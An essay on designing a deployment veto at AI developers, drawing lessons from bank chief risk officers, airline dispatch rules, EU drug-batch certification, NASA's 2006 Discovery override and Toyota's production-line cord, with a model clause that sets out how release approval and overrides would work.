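A competent CRO could leave a bank no safer if its managers become less careful once she is appointed. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that managers catch 60 of every 100 bad trades, so 40 get through. The bank then appoints a CRO who catches half of the bad trades that reach her. If the managers stay as careful as before, only 20 get through. If they relax and catch only 20, then 80 reach her and 40 get through, as many as before she arrived. If they catch only 10, then 45 get through.

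The derivatives data can't show directly that managers relaxed. Banks also didn't appoint CROs at random. *The Characteristics of Firms that Hire Chief Risk Officers* found that larger firms with more debt and less stable cash flows were more likely to start a company-wide risk programme, so some banks may have appointed a CRO because they were already moving into riskier business. Pernell herself notes that many Canadian banks appointed CROs before the crisis without getting into nearly as much trouble with derivatives. She wonders whether Canadian CROs had different aims or whether chief executives and investors restrained them.

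Bankers had noticed an effect similar to licensing. American Banker's *Don't Bank Too Much on the Chief Risk Officer* warned that a chief executive who hands full responsibility for risk to a chief risk officer is likely to get an expensive bureaucracy and "a false sense of security".

### Whether the studies conflict

Differences in what the researchers measured explain most of the apparent conflict between the three studies. One seems to find that risk officers reduce risk, another that they have no effect, and the third that they increase it.

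| Study | What differed between banks | What the researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ellul and Yerramilli, 72 banks, 1995–2010 | The standing of the CRO and the quality of the board's risk committee | Share price falls on the worst days | 5.4% to 13.2% lower for a typical difference in standing |
| Balasubramanyan and colleagues, 94 banks, 2005–2015 | Whether the law forced a bank to create a committee or appoint a CRO | Mainly the day-to-day movement of the share price | No significant effect of committees; an apparent rise for CROs that depended on the crisis years |
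| Pernell, Jung and Dobbin, 157 banks, 1995–2010 | Whether the bank had a CRO | Holdings of different kinds of derivatives | More of the riskiest kinds at banks with a CRO |

The two studies also counted CROs differently. Ellul and Yerramilli included chief credit officers and chief compliance officers with bank-wide responsibilities, while Balasubramanyan and colleagues counted only executives with "risk" in their title.

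A bank can also hold more derivatives and still lose less on its worst days. Ellul and Yerramilli found that banks with larger derivatives trading operations tended to have stronger risk management, which fits Pernell and her colleagues' results. A powerful CRO might allow more trading but block the bank's largest bets.

Researchers still disagree somewhat about whether having a CRO increases the use of derivatives. Balasubramanyan and colleagues found no significant increase at the banks that had to appoint one. The period studied may explain this, since Pernell says CROs largely turned away from risky derivatives after the crisis.

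Newer research supports the distinction between having an overseer and having a good one. *Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?*, in the *Journal of Financial and Quantitative Analysis*, found no fall in risk at banks that Dodd-Frank forced to set up a committee. Banks that chose to have one showed lower risk, especially when its members knew more about risk. Interviews with committee chairs suggested that the committees did more than approve what management wanted. But cautious banks may be more likely to choose to have a committee, so this result has the same weakness as Ellul and Yerramilli's.

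The CRO's expertise may also matter. In *The Relationship Between Chief Risk Officer Expertise, ERM Quality, and Firm Performance*, Bailey (2022) found that firms whose CRO had expertise in risk or actuarial work earned higher returns on assets, and that this expertise was particularly important during the financial crisis. Balasubramanyan and colleagues also cite a study by Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, which found that banks whose CRO reported to the board had better share returns in 2007 and 2008, but that having a risk committee made no difference.

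A firm that appoints a safety officer should therefore expect little from the appointment alone, and more if the officer is senior, expert and able to go to the board. But none of these researchers measured whether a CRO could block a transaction, so their results can't settle the argument between veto and influence. A high salary is an imperfect measure of power. It may show that colleagues take the CRO seriously, but it also gives her more to lose by refusing.

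### Three ways that banks defeated their own controls

Investigations of individual banks show more about what happens when a limit or a risk officer constrains a bank. At Lehman Brothers, an American investment bank, executives raised the firm-wide limit on the losses they were willing to risk from $2.3 billion to $4 billion, in three steps between December 2006 and December 2007, as the bank bought more commercial property and made more loans for company takeovers. Lehman filed for bankruptcy in September 2008. Anton Valukas, a lawyer the court appointed to examine why the bank had failed, described the limit in his report of March 2010.

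For some months in 2007 Lehman also left some of its largest risks out of the figure it compared with the limit. Its managers treated the limit as a soft guideline, though they had presented it to the board and to the Securities and Exchange Commission as a meaningful control. Late that year Lehman replaced its CRO, Madelyn Antoncic, with the former chief financial officer.

A limit should sometimes rise, because a bank that has grown or raised more capital can bear larger losses. Valukas did not find that Lehman's executives had breached their legal duties by taking these risks. But the bank's ability to bear losses should grow before the limit does. If executives raise the limit because the business has reached it, the limit only reflects what they have already decided to do. An assessor who looked only for breaches of the limit would have missed most of what happened at Lehman, because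 each increase brought an excess back within the limit.

HBOS, the British bank that Lloyds rescued in the 2008 crisis, removed its head of group regulatory risk, Paul Moore, in 2004 after he raised objections. In evidence to the House of Commons Treasury Committee in February 2009, Moore said he had warned the board that the bank was growing too fast and that its sales culture was out of balance with its controls. He said the chief executive, Sir James Crosby, then dismissed him, and that his job went to a sales manager with no background in risk.

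Crosby denied that he had dismissed Moore for raising concerns, though he resigned as deputy chairman of the Financial Services Authority, Britain's financial regulator, the day after Moore's evidence became public. HBOS had asked KPMG to investigate in 2005, and KPMG did not support Moore's claims, but it was also the bank's auditor and so not fully independent. Moore's warnings were mostly about sales and compliance, but the bank's largest losses came from corporate lending, so keeping him might not have saved the bank.

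In 2013 the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards concluded that risk staff at HBOS had lower status than the divisions that made the loans, and that successive group risk directors lacked the experience they needed. In such a bank, dismissing a risk officer for objecting can deter the next one from doing so. James Lam, a risk consultant who chaired the risk committee at E\*Trade Bank, tried to prevent this by requiring the chief executive to get the committee's consent before dismissing the chief risk officer.

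Credit Suisse kept its risk limit and its risk staff, but let a client, Archegos, stay over the limit. Archegos, which managed the investor Bill Hwang's fortune, used borrowed money to make huge bets on the shares of a few companies. When it defaulted in March 2021, Credit Suisse lost $5.5 billion. The person managing the bank's risk from Archegos was a former sales and marketing executive, according to FX Markets' *Stronger together*.

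The law firm Paul, Weiss investigated for the bank's board and reported in July 2021 that Credit Suisse's systems had repeatedly identified the problem. In 2020, one measure of what the bank could lose if Archegos defaulted reached more than ten times its $20 million limit. A committee responsible for risky clients discussed Archegos that September, and staff were supposed to negotiate for more collateral. They were still negotiating when the committee discussed Archegos again in March 2021, a few weeks before the default.

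Paul, Weiss found no fraud and no shortage of information. Staff in both the business and risk departments saw the breaches but did not act urgently. Archegos brought the bank only about $16 million of revenue in 2020, so in terms of the earlier formula, an unusually large gain from overruling the risk staff can't explain the lack of urgency. More likely, people had become used to the breaches, as NASA's managers had with the O-rings, and felt that talking to the client was enough.

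### What carries over to AI developers

Banks can state many of their limits in dollars and compare them with their positions every day, so investigators could measure how far Lehman had raised its limit and how far Credit Suisse had let a client exceed one. An AI developer's threshold usually depends on a judgement, such as whether a model gives a novice meaningful help with a biological weapon. A team can loosen such a threshold without rewording it, by deciding that a test with a worrying result was unrealistic. To find out whether a developer loosens its threshold whenever a model reaches it, an assessor would need to compare how the developer interpreted similar results for successive models.

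Banks also lose money often. A CRO who warns about a group of loans may be proved right within a year, and her colleagues will listen more carefully after that. The researchers above could measure danger from ordinary share prices without waiting for banks to collapse. A severe AI accident would be rare, so a veto holder might be right for years without any proof. Smaller incidents, such as customers getting round a model's safeguards, can test part of her judgement, but they may provide little evidence about the worst risks.

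A bank's CRO deals with lending, trading and new products throughout the year, and she can build influence by being reasonable about most of them. A safety officer who reviews four or five major models a year has far fewer chances to do this. Relying on influence is therefore riskier at an AI developer, and I expect a formal veto to matter more there, though the bank studies don't test this.

Shareholders bear much of the loss when a bank takes too much risk, and the studies measured risk through share prices. The worst harm from an AI model could fall on people with no connection to the developer. An officer who sought the best return for a given risk to the company, as the CROs in Pernell's study did, could approve a release that benefited shareholders but harmed other people. The officer's written duties therefore need to cover harm to people outside the company.

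A bank's CRO may also have an ally in the supervisor, who can demand the bank's records and order changes. Supervisors don't always intervene; the Securities and Exchange Commission knew that Lehman was exceeding its limits and let it continue. But a CRO can at least tell her colleagues that the supervisor will ask about a decision. OpenAI's committee has weaker support of this kind from California's attorney general.

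Licensing could happen as easily at an AI developer as at a bank. Engineers who know that a safety committee will review their model may test it less thoroughly themselves, particularly near a deadline. A developer can check for this by counting the serious problems that product teams find before a model reaches the committee and those that the committee's testers find afterwards. If the teams' share falls after the committee starts work, the committee's testing may be replacing theirs instead of adding to it.

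## Writing the veto: holder, trigger, default and override

Someone drafting a deployment veto for an AI developer can borrow from several industries. Airlines have a good rule about who decides, banks have rules that protect the person who decides, and drug makers have a rule for what happens if that person says nothing. NASA's 2006 launch of the shuttle Discovery over its safety chief's objections shows how an override works in practice.

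### Holder: one officer, a committee or two keys

A single officer who holds the veto can decide quickly and can't blame colleagues for a bad approval. But managers then have only one person to pressure, as Thiokol's did when they told Robert Lund to take off his engineering hat. A committee is harder to pressure or replace, though its members may leave the investigating to one another. A third option is to require approval from two people in different positions.

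On American airlines, a scheduled flight needs the approval of both the captain and a dispatcher, a licensed employee on the ground who plans the flight and follows its progress. Under eCFR's *Responsibility for dispatch release*, neither may sign the release unless both think the flight will be safe. The Federal Aviation Administration's *Responsibility for operational control* (2014), which covers domestic flights, makes them jointly responsible for planning, delaying and releasing a flight. The dispatcher must cancel or replan the flight if either of them thinks it can't operate safely.

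The captain knows the state of the aircraft and crew, while the dispatcher can see the weather along the whole route. According to the eCFR, a dispatcher may not release a flight without being thoroughly familiar with that weather, so not knowing it can't excuse a bad release. Dispatchers may let someone else sign for them, but they may not delegate the decision. Airlines also cancel flights so often that a dispatcher who stops one is unlikely to make an enemy who could damage their career. An AI developer may release only a few major models a year, so blocking one carries more of that risk.

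How veto holders combine their votes matters more than how many holders there are. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose each holder, deciding independently, would refuse 60% of dangerous releases and 10% of safe ones.

| Arrangement (invented numbers) | Dangerous releases stopped | Safe releases stopped |
|---|---|---|
| One officer | 60% | 10% |
| Two keys, so either person can refuse | 84% | 19% |
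| Committee of three, two votes needed to refuse | 65% | 3% |
| Committee of three, any member can refuse | 94% | 27% |
| Committee of three, all must agree to refuse | 22% | 0.1% |

A committee that decides by majority stops only slightly more of the dangerous releases than one officer does, and its main advantage is that it stops fewer safe ones. A two-key rule, which lets either of two people block a release, stops many more of the dangerous ones but nearly doubles the false alarms. A firm that finds those false alarms intolerable will look for a way round the veto.

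The figures also apply only if the holders don't share a blind spot. If they all rely on one summary that leaves out the danger half the time, every figure in the middle column halves. A second key is therefore worth little unless its holder has a separate source of information. An AI developer could give one key to a senior safety researcher who knows the model and the other to an outside director with the money to commission tests.

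*How to Design an AI Ethics Board* (2023), by Jonas Schuett, Anka Reuel and Alexis Carlier, sets out five design choices: the board's responsibilities, its legal structure, its members, its resources, and how it makes decisions and whether they bind the company. It lists options for each and doesn't recommend a single model. For a veto, the most important question is whether the board's decisions are binding, because otherwise even a board of eminent people can only advise.

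### Protection: appointment, pay, budget and dismissal

Bank regulators have written detailed protections for the chief risk officer (CRO). The Federal Reserve's rule for large banks requires the CRO to report directly to both the chief executive and the board's risk committee, and requires the CRO's pay to be consistent with giving an objective assessment of risk. The 2014 guidelines from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, another American regulator, require the board or its risk committee to approve the appointment, removal and annual pay of a large bank's most senior risk executive.

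The European Union's 2013 banking directive requires a bank's head of risk to be an independent senior manager with access to the board in its supervisory role. The bank may not remove that person without the board's prior approval, and it must give the risk staff enough authority and resources to do their work.

These rules would have made it harder for a chief executive to do what Paul Moore accused Sir James Crosby of doing at HBOS, but they would not have stopped a board that agreed with the chief executive. They also deal mainly with formal removal, and a firm can get rid of a risk officer in other ways, such as reorganising her job, leaving her out of meetings or freezing her team's hiring. The EU's data protection law is broader and forbids companies to dismiss or penalise data protection officers for doing their job. A drafter could copy the word "penalise", and should also give the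 veto holder control of a budget, because NASA's shuttle managers paid for the safety staff's work and so had power over them without having to dismiss anyone.

Britain has instead tried to deter silence. Since 2016, its regulators have been able to penalise a senior manager at a bank if the bank broke a rule in her area and she did not take reasonable steps to prevent it. One case came close to being about a bad launch decision. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined Carlos Abarca, the former chief information officer of TSB, £81,620 over the bank's disastrous move to a new computer system in 2018. It found that he had not made sure that TSB got enough assurance that its supplier was ready.

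In the refusal formula, personal liability raises *a*, the blame that the holder avoids by objecting. But it may also encourage her to collect paperwork proving that she took reasonable steps, whether or not those steps reduced any danger. Parliament first planned to make managers prove that they had acted reasonably, but dropped that plan before the rule took effect and left the burden of proof with the regulator. Liability that falls only on the holder also does not restrain an executive who overrules her, so it should fall on whoever makes the decision, including a chief executive who releases a model over her refusal.

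Schuett has also proposed that AI developers adopt two practices from banking. His *Three Lines of Defense Against Risks From AI* (2023) applies the banks' three-way division of responsibility for risk to AI developers. In *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (2023), he argues that auditors who report to the board could find weaknesses in risk management, give directors information that management has not filtered, and receive reports from whistleblowers. Internal audit could also help a veto holder, who otherwise has few ways to discover that people below her did not pass on a warning.

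The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, turned much of this into commitments for the developers that sign it. Signatories must assign responsibility for overseeing, owning, monitoring and auditing severe risks to different people, and whoever monitors the risks must not also run the business that creates them. The code doesn't require any of these people to have the power to block a release.

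An AI developer could easily adopt the three lines of defence and repeat the problems seen in banking. The Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards, which investigated HBOS, also concluded that the three lines had promoted "a wholly misplaced sense of security" and that responsibilities had blurred.

### Trigger: a threshold or the holder's judgement

A fixed threshold, such as a score on a test of whether a model helps novices with biological weapons, lets a product team anticipate a refusal. It also spares the veto holder from defending a personal opinion. But a threshold covers only dangers that somebody foresaw, and the firm can change it. Lehman raised its risk limit three times in a year, and Anthropic replaced its 2023 commitment to pause with plans that depend partly on what other developers do.

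A trigger based on the holder's judgement can cover a danger that nobody has written down. But staff find it harder to predict than a written rule, so it deters less, and every refusal becomes an argument about the holder's good sense.

Airlines rely on judgement, since the captain and dispatcher need only believe that a flight is unsafe. Medicine releases depend mostly on fixed specifications. In the EU, a Qualified Person, a specialist with legally defined qualifications, checks each batch against the specifications in the product's marketing authorisation (its licence). The European Commission's *Annex 16* (2015) allows some discretion. The Qualified Person may certify a batch after something unexpected happens during manufacture, provided the batch still meets its specifications and an assessment concludes that the effect is negligible. But the firm can't loosen the standard by itself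 when a batch fails, and it may have to apply for a change to its licence to keep making the drug in the new way.

A developer without a licence can imitate this by freezing its thresholds when it starts testing a model. Executives could still change the thresholds, but only for later models, so they would have to argue for a looser standard before they knew which release would need it.

The drafter must also decide what the threshold measures. In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Leonie Koessler, Schuett and Markus Anderljung distinguish limits on what a model can do from limits on risk itself, such as the yearly probability of a given number of deaths. They think risk estimates are still too unreliable to decide releases directly, and suggest using them to help set capability limits. Capability limits suit a veto because its holder can check a capability test more easily than a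 forecast of deaths. But the firm can weaken the threshold by dismissing a worrying test result as unrealistic.

People also misapply rules whose purpose they have forgotten. In a NASA (2007) oral history, Bryan O'Connor, the agency's safety chief, described a rule against launching through thick cloud with a freezing layer. The rule existed because a rocket's plume can trigger lightning, as NASA learned when lightning struck Apollo 12. In 1987, an Atlas launch team apparently didn't know this and asked about icing instead. Lightning struck the rocket and destroyed it. Flight controllers in Houston responded by printing a short reason beside each of their rules. A reason beside each AI threshold would help a veto holder recognise when the threshold covers a new case.

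The best trigger probably combines the two approaches, so that the holder must refuse if the model crosses a threshold and may refuse over any other serious danger. Clause 11 of OpenAI's memorandum with California already provides the discretionary part. The compulsory part protects the holder, who can say she had no choice. It should also put the burden of proof on the product team, so that a missing or inconclusive test counts as a reason to refuse.

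O'Connor wanted safety engineers to say "yes if" instead of "no because", and to help designers find another way to meet a standard's purpose. A veto holder who names the test or safeguard that would change her mind is easier to work with, and product teams may tell her more. But the shuttle had thousands of waivers, many of which probably began as a sensible "yes if", so somebody has to check before the release that the condition has been met.

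### Default: why silence should block

With a sign-off, the product team has to get the holder's approval before launch, so she doesn't have to interrupt a launch that everyone else expects to go ahead, as she would under a plain veto. The launch waits while she asks another question or requests another test. She never has to object openly, which lowers *k*, her personal loss from refusing. Her name is also on every approval, which raises the blame she would face for a bad one.

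The Qualified Person's certification is a sign-off in this sense. A manufacturer may not sell or supply a batch in the EU until the Qualified Person has certified it in a register that inspectors can examine. Until then, the batch stays at the factory or travels under quarantine to an approved site. Annex 16 requires safeguards to keep uncertified batches out of saleable stock, which can be as simple as separate storage and labels. An AI developer could copy this by making its deployment software require the holder's digital key to publish a model.

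The obvious drawback is that an absent holder blocks every release. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2001/83/EC* (2001) deals with this by requiring a manufacturer to have at least one Qualified Person "permanently and continuously at his disposal". Some firms still rely on part-time or contract staff, and the MHRA Inspectorate's *Maintaining control* (2020), a post by Britain's medicines inspectors, notes that such firms need to keep the market supplied while the Qualified Person has other duties or can't travel. An AI developer should name a deputy in advance, because otherwise an executive will choose one on the day and will probably pick someone inclined to approve the release.

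An AI developer should not copy the directive's rule that a manufacturer who personally has the right qualifications may act as his own Qualified Person, because it guarantees competence but not independence. The EU is replacing the directive with legislation that enters into force on 23 December 2026, according to RAPS's *EU's new pharmaceutical legislation to enter into force this month* (2026). The transition period lasts until 2028. *EU Reaches Landmark on Reform of Pharmaceutical Legislation* explains that the new legislation keeps the Qualified Person and sets out the required qualifications in an annex.

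A sign-off can become a routine signature. Under Annex 16, the Qualified Person must personally ensure only three things: that the manufacturing licence permits certification, that the batch meets any extra national requirements, and that the register is complete. She may delegate 21 other tasks, including checks on ingredients, test results and investigations. Some delegation is unavoidable, because nobody could personally check every step of making a drug. But her signature is then only as reliable as the work of people she may seldom meet, and under Annex 16 she should have continuing assurance that she can rely on them. *Interesting Analysis of GMP Inspections published*, which discusses British inspection findings from 2015, shows that inspectors expect her to do more than check records in an office and sign.

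Signed approvals also become outdated, as Thiokol's certificate for Challenger's boosters did when the forecast turned cold. American rules for charter flights avoid this problem by requiring a new release before an aircraft can continue if it has been on the ground at an intermediate airport for more than six hours. If Thiokol's certificate had lapsed when the forecast changed, the people who wanted to launch would have had to ask for a new one.

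### Override: forbidden, or allowed at a price

An airline executive cannot lawfully sign in the dispatcher's place, and a drug company's chief executive cannot lawfully release an uncertified batch. Forbidding overrides gives a refusal the most force, but it also means nobody can correct a mistaken one, so a firm may appoint timid veto holders or stop sending them decisions. European banking guidelines take a middle course. A bank that gives its head of risk a veto over decisions below board level should define the veto's scope, the procedure for appeals and the board's part in them.

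A firm that allows overrides has to make them burdensome enough that executives don't use them routinely. NASA's experience with Discovery shows which burdens are worth imposing.

In July 2005, on the first flight after the Columbia accident, Discovery's fuel tank shed a one-pound piece of foam. NASA removed the type of foam structure that had broken, but the tank still had 37 ice/frost ramps, thick pieces of foam over the metal fittings that hold pipes and cables to its side. A new design for the ramps failed wind tunnel tests. Managers decided to fly the old ones for at least a few missions while engineers developed something better.

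The heaviest piece of ramp foam known to have come off in flight weighed 0.09 pounds. Harwood (2006) reported in *Officials tell reporters about 'no-go' shuttle launch votes* that computer models suggested pieces of up to 0.2 pounds could break away and, at the worst moment and place, cause catastrophic damage. NASA's engineers classified the hazard as "probable/catastrophic", meaning they thought such damage was probable over about 100 flights. Only about 17 flights remained, but no shuttle had ever flown with a hazard in that category.

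Wayne Hale, the shuttle programme manager, favoured flying. But he put the ramps at the top of the risk chart because he believed the programme manager should not accept so large a risk alone. That sent the decision to NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin.

The two-day flight readiness review ended on 17 June 2006. About 250 people were in the room and others listened from overflow rooms, according to the transcript of NASA's *STS-121 Post Flight Readiness Review Briefing* (2006). When Bill Gerstenmaier, the head of space operations, polled the review board, everyone was "go" except O'Connor and the chief engineer, Chris Scolese. The two men crossed out their agreement on the flight certificate and handwrote their objections. Scolese's began, "I remain no go based on potential loss of vehicle".

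A propulsion engineering group from three NASA centres also considered the risk unacceptable, according to NASASpaceflight's *Dissent against STS-121 launch was widespread* (2006). But the engineers were divided, and so was O'Connor's own office.

Griffin told reporters the same afternoon that NASA would launch. He described everything the safety office and the chief engineer had told him as advice and said that the decision was his. He added that NASA wouldn't need an administrator if everybody had to agree before a flight. He accepted what he called "programmatic risk", the risk of losing the shuttle and with it the programme, and said that he would move to shut the programme down if NASA lost another shuttle. He denied that he was risking the crew, arguing that foam couldn't stop the shuttle from reaching orbit and that the astronauts could wait on the International Space Station for rescue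 if foam damaged the heat shield.

Griffin also had a schedule to keep. The shuttle would retire in 2010, and he didn't want delays at that point to force NASA to rush six flights in the final year. He said O'Connor and Scolese were not paid to worry about that.

His argument about the ramps themselves was weaker. He thought "probable" was the wrong label because the shuttle had flown 114 times without losing a vehicle to ramp foam. But if "probable" meant, for illustration, an even chance of disaster over 100 flights, the chance of 114 flights without one would still be about 45%, so the record was weak evidence against the engineers' label. On that assumption, the risk was only about 0.7% on the next flight but about 11% over 17 flights. Flying once or twice was much easier to defend than flying the old ramps until the shuttle retired, and Griffin set no firm limit beyond "a few" flights.

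The rescue plan was also flawed because the rescue shuttle, Atlantis, would have had the same ramps. NASA had no time to change them first. O'Connor admitted to Harwood that launching it would be a hard decision.

O'Connor and Scolese could have made one last private appeal to Griffin but did not. In an Associated Press interview that appeared in Fox News' *NASA Safety Chief Comes Out Against Discovery Launch*, O'Connor said he didn't appeal mainly because he didn't believe the astronauts' lives were in danger. He said he would have appealed if he had, and called the decision "a real close call". Another reason was that an appeal would normally take a dispute up to the administrator, but Griffin had sat through the review and formally accepted the risk there, so the decision had already been made at the level O'Connor wanted.

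O'Connor seems unlikely to have acted out of fear for his job. Ten years earlier he had resigned as head of the shuttle programme over a reorganisation that he thought would endanger crews, and he said this disagreement was nowhere near as serious. But he did see schedule pressure, though Hale denied that it had any influence on safety. NASA's press office had also announced that the two men would not give interviews, and released a statement in their names saying that the agency was accepting the risk "with its eyes wide open" (NASA, 2006). NASA's spokesman said the two had written it together, but O'Connor said the press office had written it and they had approved it.

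Discovery launched on 4 July and landed safely on 17 July. The safe landing is weak evidence that Griffin was right, because even his critics would have expected a single flight to succeed.

This override was handled far better than the decision to launch Challenger. The person who overruled the objectors had heard them in full, put his own name to the decision, and explained it publicly the same day. Neither O'Connor nor Hale could recall an earlier launch over the safety office's objections, so such overrides had not become routine. The main thing missing was an expiry after a fixed number of flights. Without one, the exception could have become a precedent, as the waivers for Challenger's O-rings did.

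An AI developer should require anyone who disagrees with a refusal to appeal it, so that the veto holder doesn't have to act again to make the refusal stand. In 2006, O'Connor and Scolese would have had to take further action for their objections to count. NASA's *Waiver FAQs*, guidance archived in 2008, instead leaves any appeal to the programme when a technical authority, an official independent of the programme, applies a requirement that the authority set. The authority's direction is binding, and the programme can accept it or ask for a review higher up.

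Griffin's distinction between the shuttle and its crew doesn't carry over well to AI. He could reasonably accept the loss of a vehicle and a programme that he was responsible for. An AI developer's chief executive who overrides a refusal over biological weapons accepts a risk to people who have no say in the decision. The shuttle's crew could also have waited on the space station, but there is no similar fallback once someone has downloaded a model's weights. These differences are a strong reason not to give the power to override to the executive who wants the release.

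Overruling advisers can also hurt a commercial firm. In 2022 the ethics board of Axon, which makes Taser stun guns, voted eight to four against a limited trial of drones armed with Tasers. Weeks later, after a school shooting in Texas, the company announced plans for such drones anyway. Nine of the board's twelve members resigned, and Axon put the project on hold. The board had no veto, but its members could embarrass the company by resigning. Because they could do so only once, resignation is a poor substitute for a rule that makes every override public.

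### A model clause

The illustrative clause below requires sign-off by one officer, sets a compulsory threshold, and includes an override that only the board can use.

> The company shall not give customers or the public access to a new or materially changed model until the Safety Officer approves that release in writing. Approval lapses after 14 days, or sooner if new evidence of serious harm appears. The Officer shall receive all test results ten working days beforehand and may order further tests. The Officer shall refuse unless the product team shows that the model meets every threshold in force when testing began, and may refuse over any other risk of serious harm to anyone. Only the board may override a refusal, and it may not override one based on a threshold. An override requires a recorded vote after hearing the Officer and applies only to that release. The board shall publish its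 reasons and wait seven days before release. Only the independent directors may appoint or dismiss the Officer or set the Officer's pay or budget. Dismissal within a year of a refusal requires proof of misconduct.

| Phrase | What it prevents |
|---|---|
| "customers or the public" | A launch to selected customers under the name of a preview. Outside testers can still have access. |
| "new or materially changed" | Avoiding review by calling a new model an update. |
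| "approves that release in writing" | Treating silence, or approval of an earlier model, as consent. |
| "lapses after 14 days" | Relying on an old approval after the facts have changed, as with Challenger. |
| "all test results ten working days beforehand" | A late summary that leaves out the main danger. |
| "may order further tests" | Managers demanding proof while withholding the means of getting it, as with Columbia. |
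| "unless the product team shows" | Making the Officer prove that the model is dangerous. |
| "in force when testing began" | Loosening a threshold because a model has crossed it. |
| "any other risk of serious harm to anyone" | Approving a danger that no threshold covers, or one that falls only on outsiders. |
| "recorded vote after hearing the Officer" | Directors claiming later that they never knew of the objection. |
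| "for that release alone" | One exception becoming the argument for the next. |
| "publish its reasons and wait seven days" | A quiet override on the eve of a launch. |
| "may not override a refusal based on a threshold" | Trading away the firm's own minimum standard under commercial pressure. |
| "appoint, dismiss or pay" and "budget" | Control of the Officer by the executives whose products she reviews. |
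| "within a year of a refusal" | Punishing a refusal once attention has moved on. |

Some of these choices are debatable. Ten working days is a long time in a race with a competitor, and an urgent security fix would need a faster route. Publishing reasons could reveal a dangerous capability, so the board might have to give the details to a regulator and only an outline to the public. The ban on overriding threshold refusals could tempt executives to set very loose thresholds at the start, so the Officer should have to agree to them.

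The clause doesn't cover a model that the company uses only internally, and nothing in it prevents its repeal. If the board can delete the clause by a simple majority, it can release a model the clause would have blocked the next day. The clause should therefore be in the company's charter or in an agreement with an outside body that must consent to any change. OpenAI's memorandum with California offers only partial protection, because it gives the attorney general notice of a change but no power to refuse it.

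## Keeping the veto in use and checking it from outside

A firm can write a safety veto into its charter and then go years without anyone using it. Some people think the holder should use her veto regularly so that people remember she has it. Others think each refusal uses up goodwill that she will need for the release that matters most.

### Reputation and goodwill

The argument for using the veto comes from two 1982 papers, one by the economists David Kreps and Robert Wilson and the other by Paul Milgrom and John Roberts. Both discuss a chain store that faces a new rival in one town after another and threatens each with a price war. A price war costs the store more than sharing a town, so it has no reason to fight in the last town. Fighting in the second-to-last town therefore wouldn't deter the last rival, so the store has no reason to fight there either. The same reasoning applies to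 every earlier town, and no rival believes the threat. But if rivals think the store's manager might be someone who always fights, even an ordinary manager gains by fighting early, because each price war keeps later rivals unsure.

A veto holder is in the store's position, with product teams as the rivals. In Kreps and Wilson's version, a rival gains *b* if the store gives way, loses 1 − *b* if the store fights, and gets nothing by staying away. When *n* rivals remain, counting the one now deciding, that rival stays away if the probability that the manager always fights is greater than *b*ⁿ. As an invented example, suppose *b* is 0.5 and teams see a 1% chance that the veto holder always fights. They then hold back as long as at least seven launches remain, because 0.5⁷ is about 0.8%. Over 20 launches, the first 14 teams propose nothing the holder would refuse, although they think it 99% likely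 that she dislikes fights as much as anyone.

She could therefore go 14 launches without a refusal and keep her reputation, since nobody has tested it. She would lose it if she gave way once on a risky release and other teams heard. So the model supports refusing whenever a refusal is justified, particularly early on, but not refusing often for its own sake. It also predicts more risky proposals as her term runs out.

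The reply is that a veto holder, unlike a chain store, has a boss. Product teams can appeal to the chief executive, call a new model an update, or get the holder's job redesigned. In the earlier invented example of informal authority, the chief executive tolerated any refusal that cost him up to 40. If the holder blocks safe launches to look tough, and this halves her value to him, his limit falls to 20. He then overturns a refusal costing 30 that he would previously have accepted.

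Neither argument says how people behave when an organisation actually wants them to stop things often.

### Toyota's cord

Toyota's assembly workers can pull a cord when they find a fault. BBC News' *The triumph of lean production* (2007) reported that workers at the company's plant in Georgetown, Kentucky, pulled it 2,000 times a week, while workers at Ford's new truck plant in Dearborn, Michigan, pulled theirs twice a week. These figures come from one news report and aren't adjusted for plant size, but size alone can't explain a thousandfold difference.

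Most pulls of the cord don't stop production. According to Lean Blog's *Thirty Years Later, “Keep the Line Running” Is Still the Message* (2026), a pull calls a team leader, and the line keeps moving while the leader and the worker try to fix the problem. The line stops only if the vehicle reaches a fixed position before they solve it. After a visit to a Toyota plant, Lean Blog (2012) reported that the plant had about one team leader for every eight workers and that the leader arrived within seconds. Pulling the cord causes little disruption because Toyota employs many people to respond to it.

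The BBC blamed Ford's low figure on generations of mistrust between workers and managers. Jeffrey Liker, who has written about Toyota's culture, thought this was accurate but incomplete. In an interview later added to Lean Blog's *2,000 vs. 2* (2007), he said Ford had worked with former Toyota staff for a couple of years before the plant opened and had created team leaders to respond when workers pulled the cord. Ford's finance department then compared the plant with another that built the same trucks without team leaders, and threatened to cut the role unless it proved its value. Ford eventually cut it. Liker believes the system would have worked with more time, but says he can't prove it.

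A similar shortage may have affected Hino, a truck maker that Toyota controlled. An employee at its West Virginia plant wrote in 2019 that team leaders were usually covering a workstation and so weren't free to help. Mark Graban, who writes Lean Blog, also read about sixty recent reviews by Ford workers. In one, a Louisville worker wrote, "The line doesn't stop." Graban warns that anonymous reviews can't establish how a plant operates.

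An AI developer that wants its staff to raise concerns early therefore needs testers with time to respond. If every tester is working on the next launch, no one will look into a concern raised on Tuesday until after Friday's release.

### Virginia Mason's alerts

Executives from the Virginia Mason hospital in Seattle visited Toyota in 2002 and wanted their own version of the cord that workers there pull to stop the production line. *Safety Crusade* (Kenney, 2011), a chapter of a book about the hospital, describes the resulting system, in which any employee could call a Patient Safety Alert and a senior executive had to respond immediately.

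Staff were reluctant to raise alerts at first. Some said they had reported problems before and nothing had happened, and nurses feared doctors' anger. The hospital also accepted alerts only about "significant" events, so executives spent their time arguing over which events qualified. In February 2005 it dropped that condition and began sorting alerts by colour. About 1% are red, for serious harm or the threat of it, and 8% are orange. The rest are yellow, for lesser problems such as an out-of-date tuna sandwich.

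| Date | Use of the alerts |
|---|---|
| Start of 2004 | About a third of employees had reported one |
| Around 2010 | More than 15,000 since 2002 |
| September 2014 | The 50,000th alert |
| End of 2014 | An average of 879 a month, a record, with a target of 1,000 |

The later figures come from Virginia Mason Institute's *Patient Safety Survey Participation Sharply Increases*. If 1% of alerts were still red in 2014, the hospital had about nine serious alerts a month among hundreds of small ones, so calling an alert was routine.

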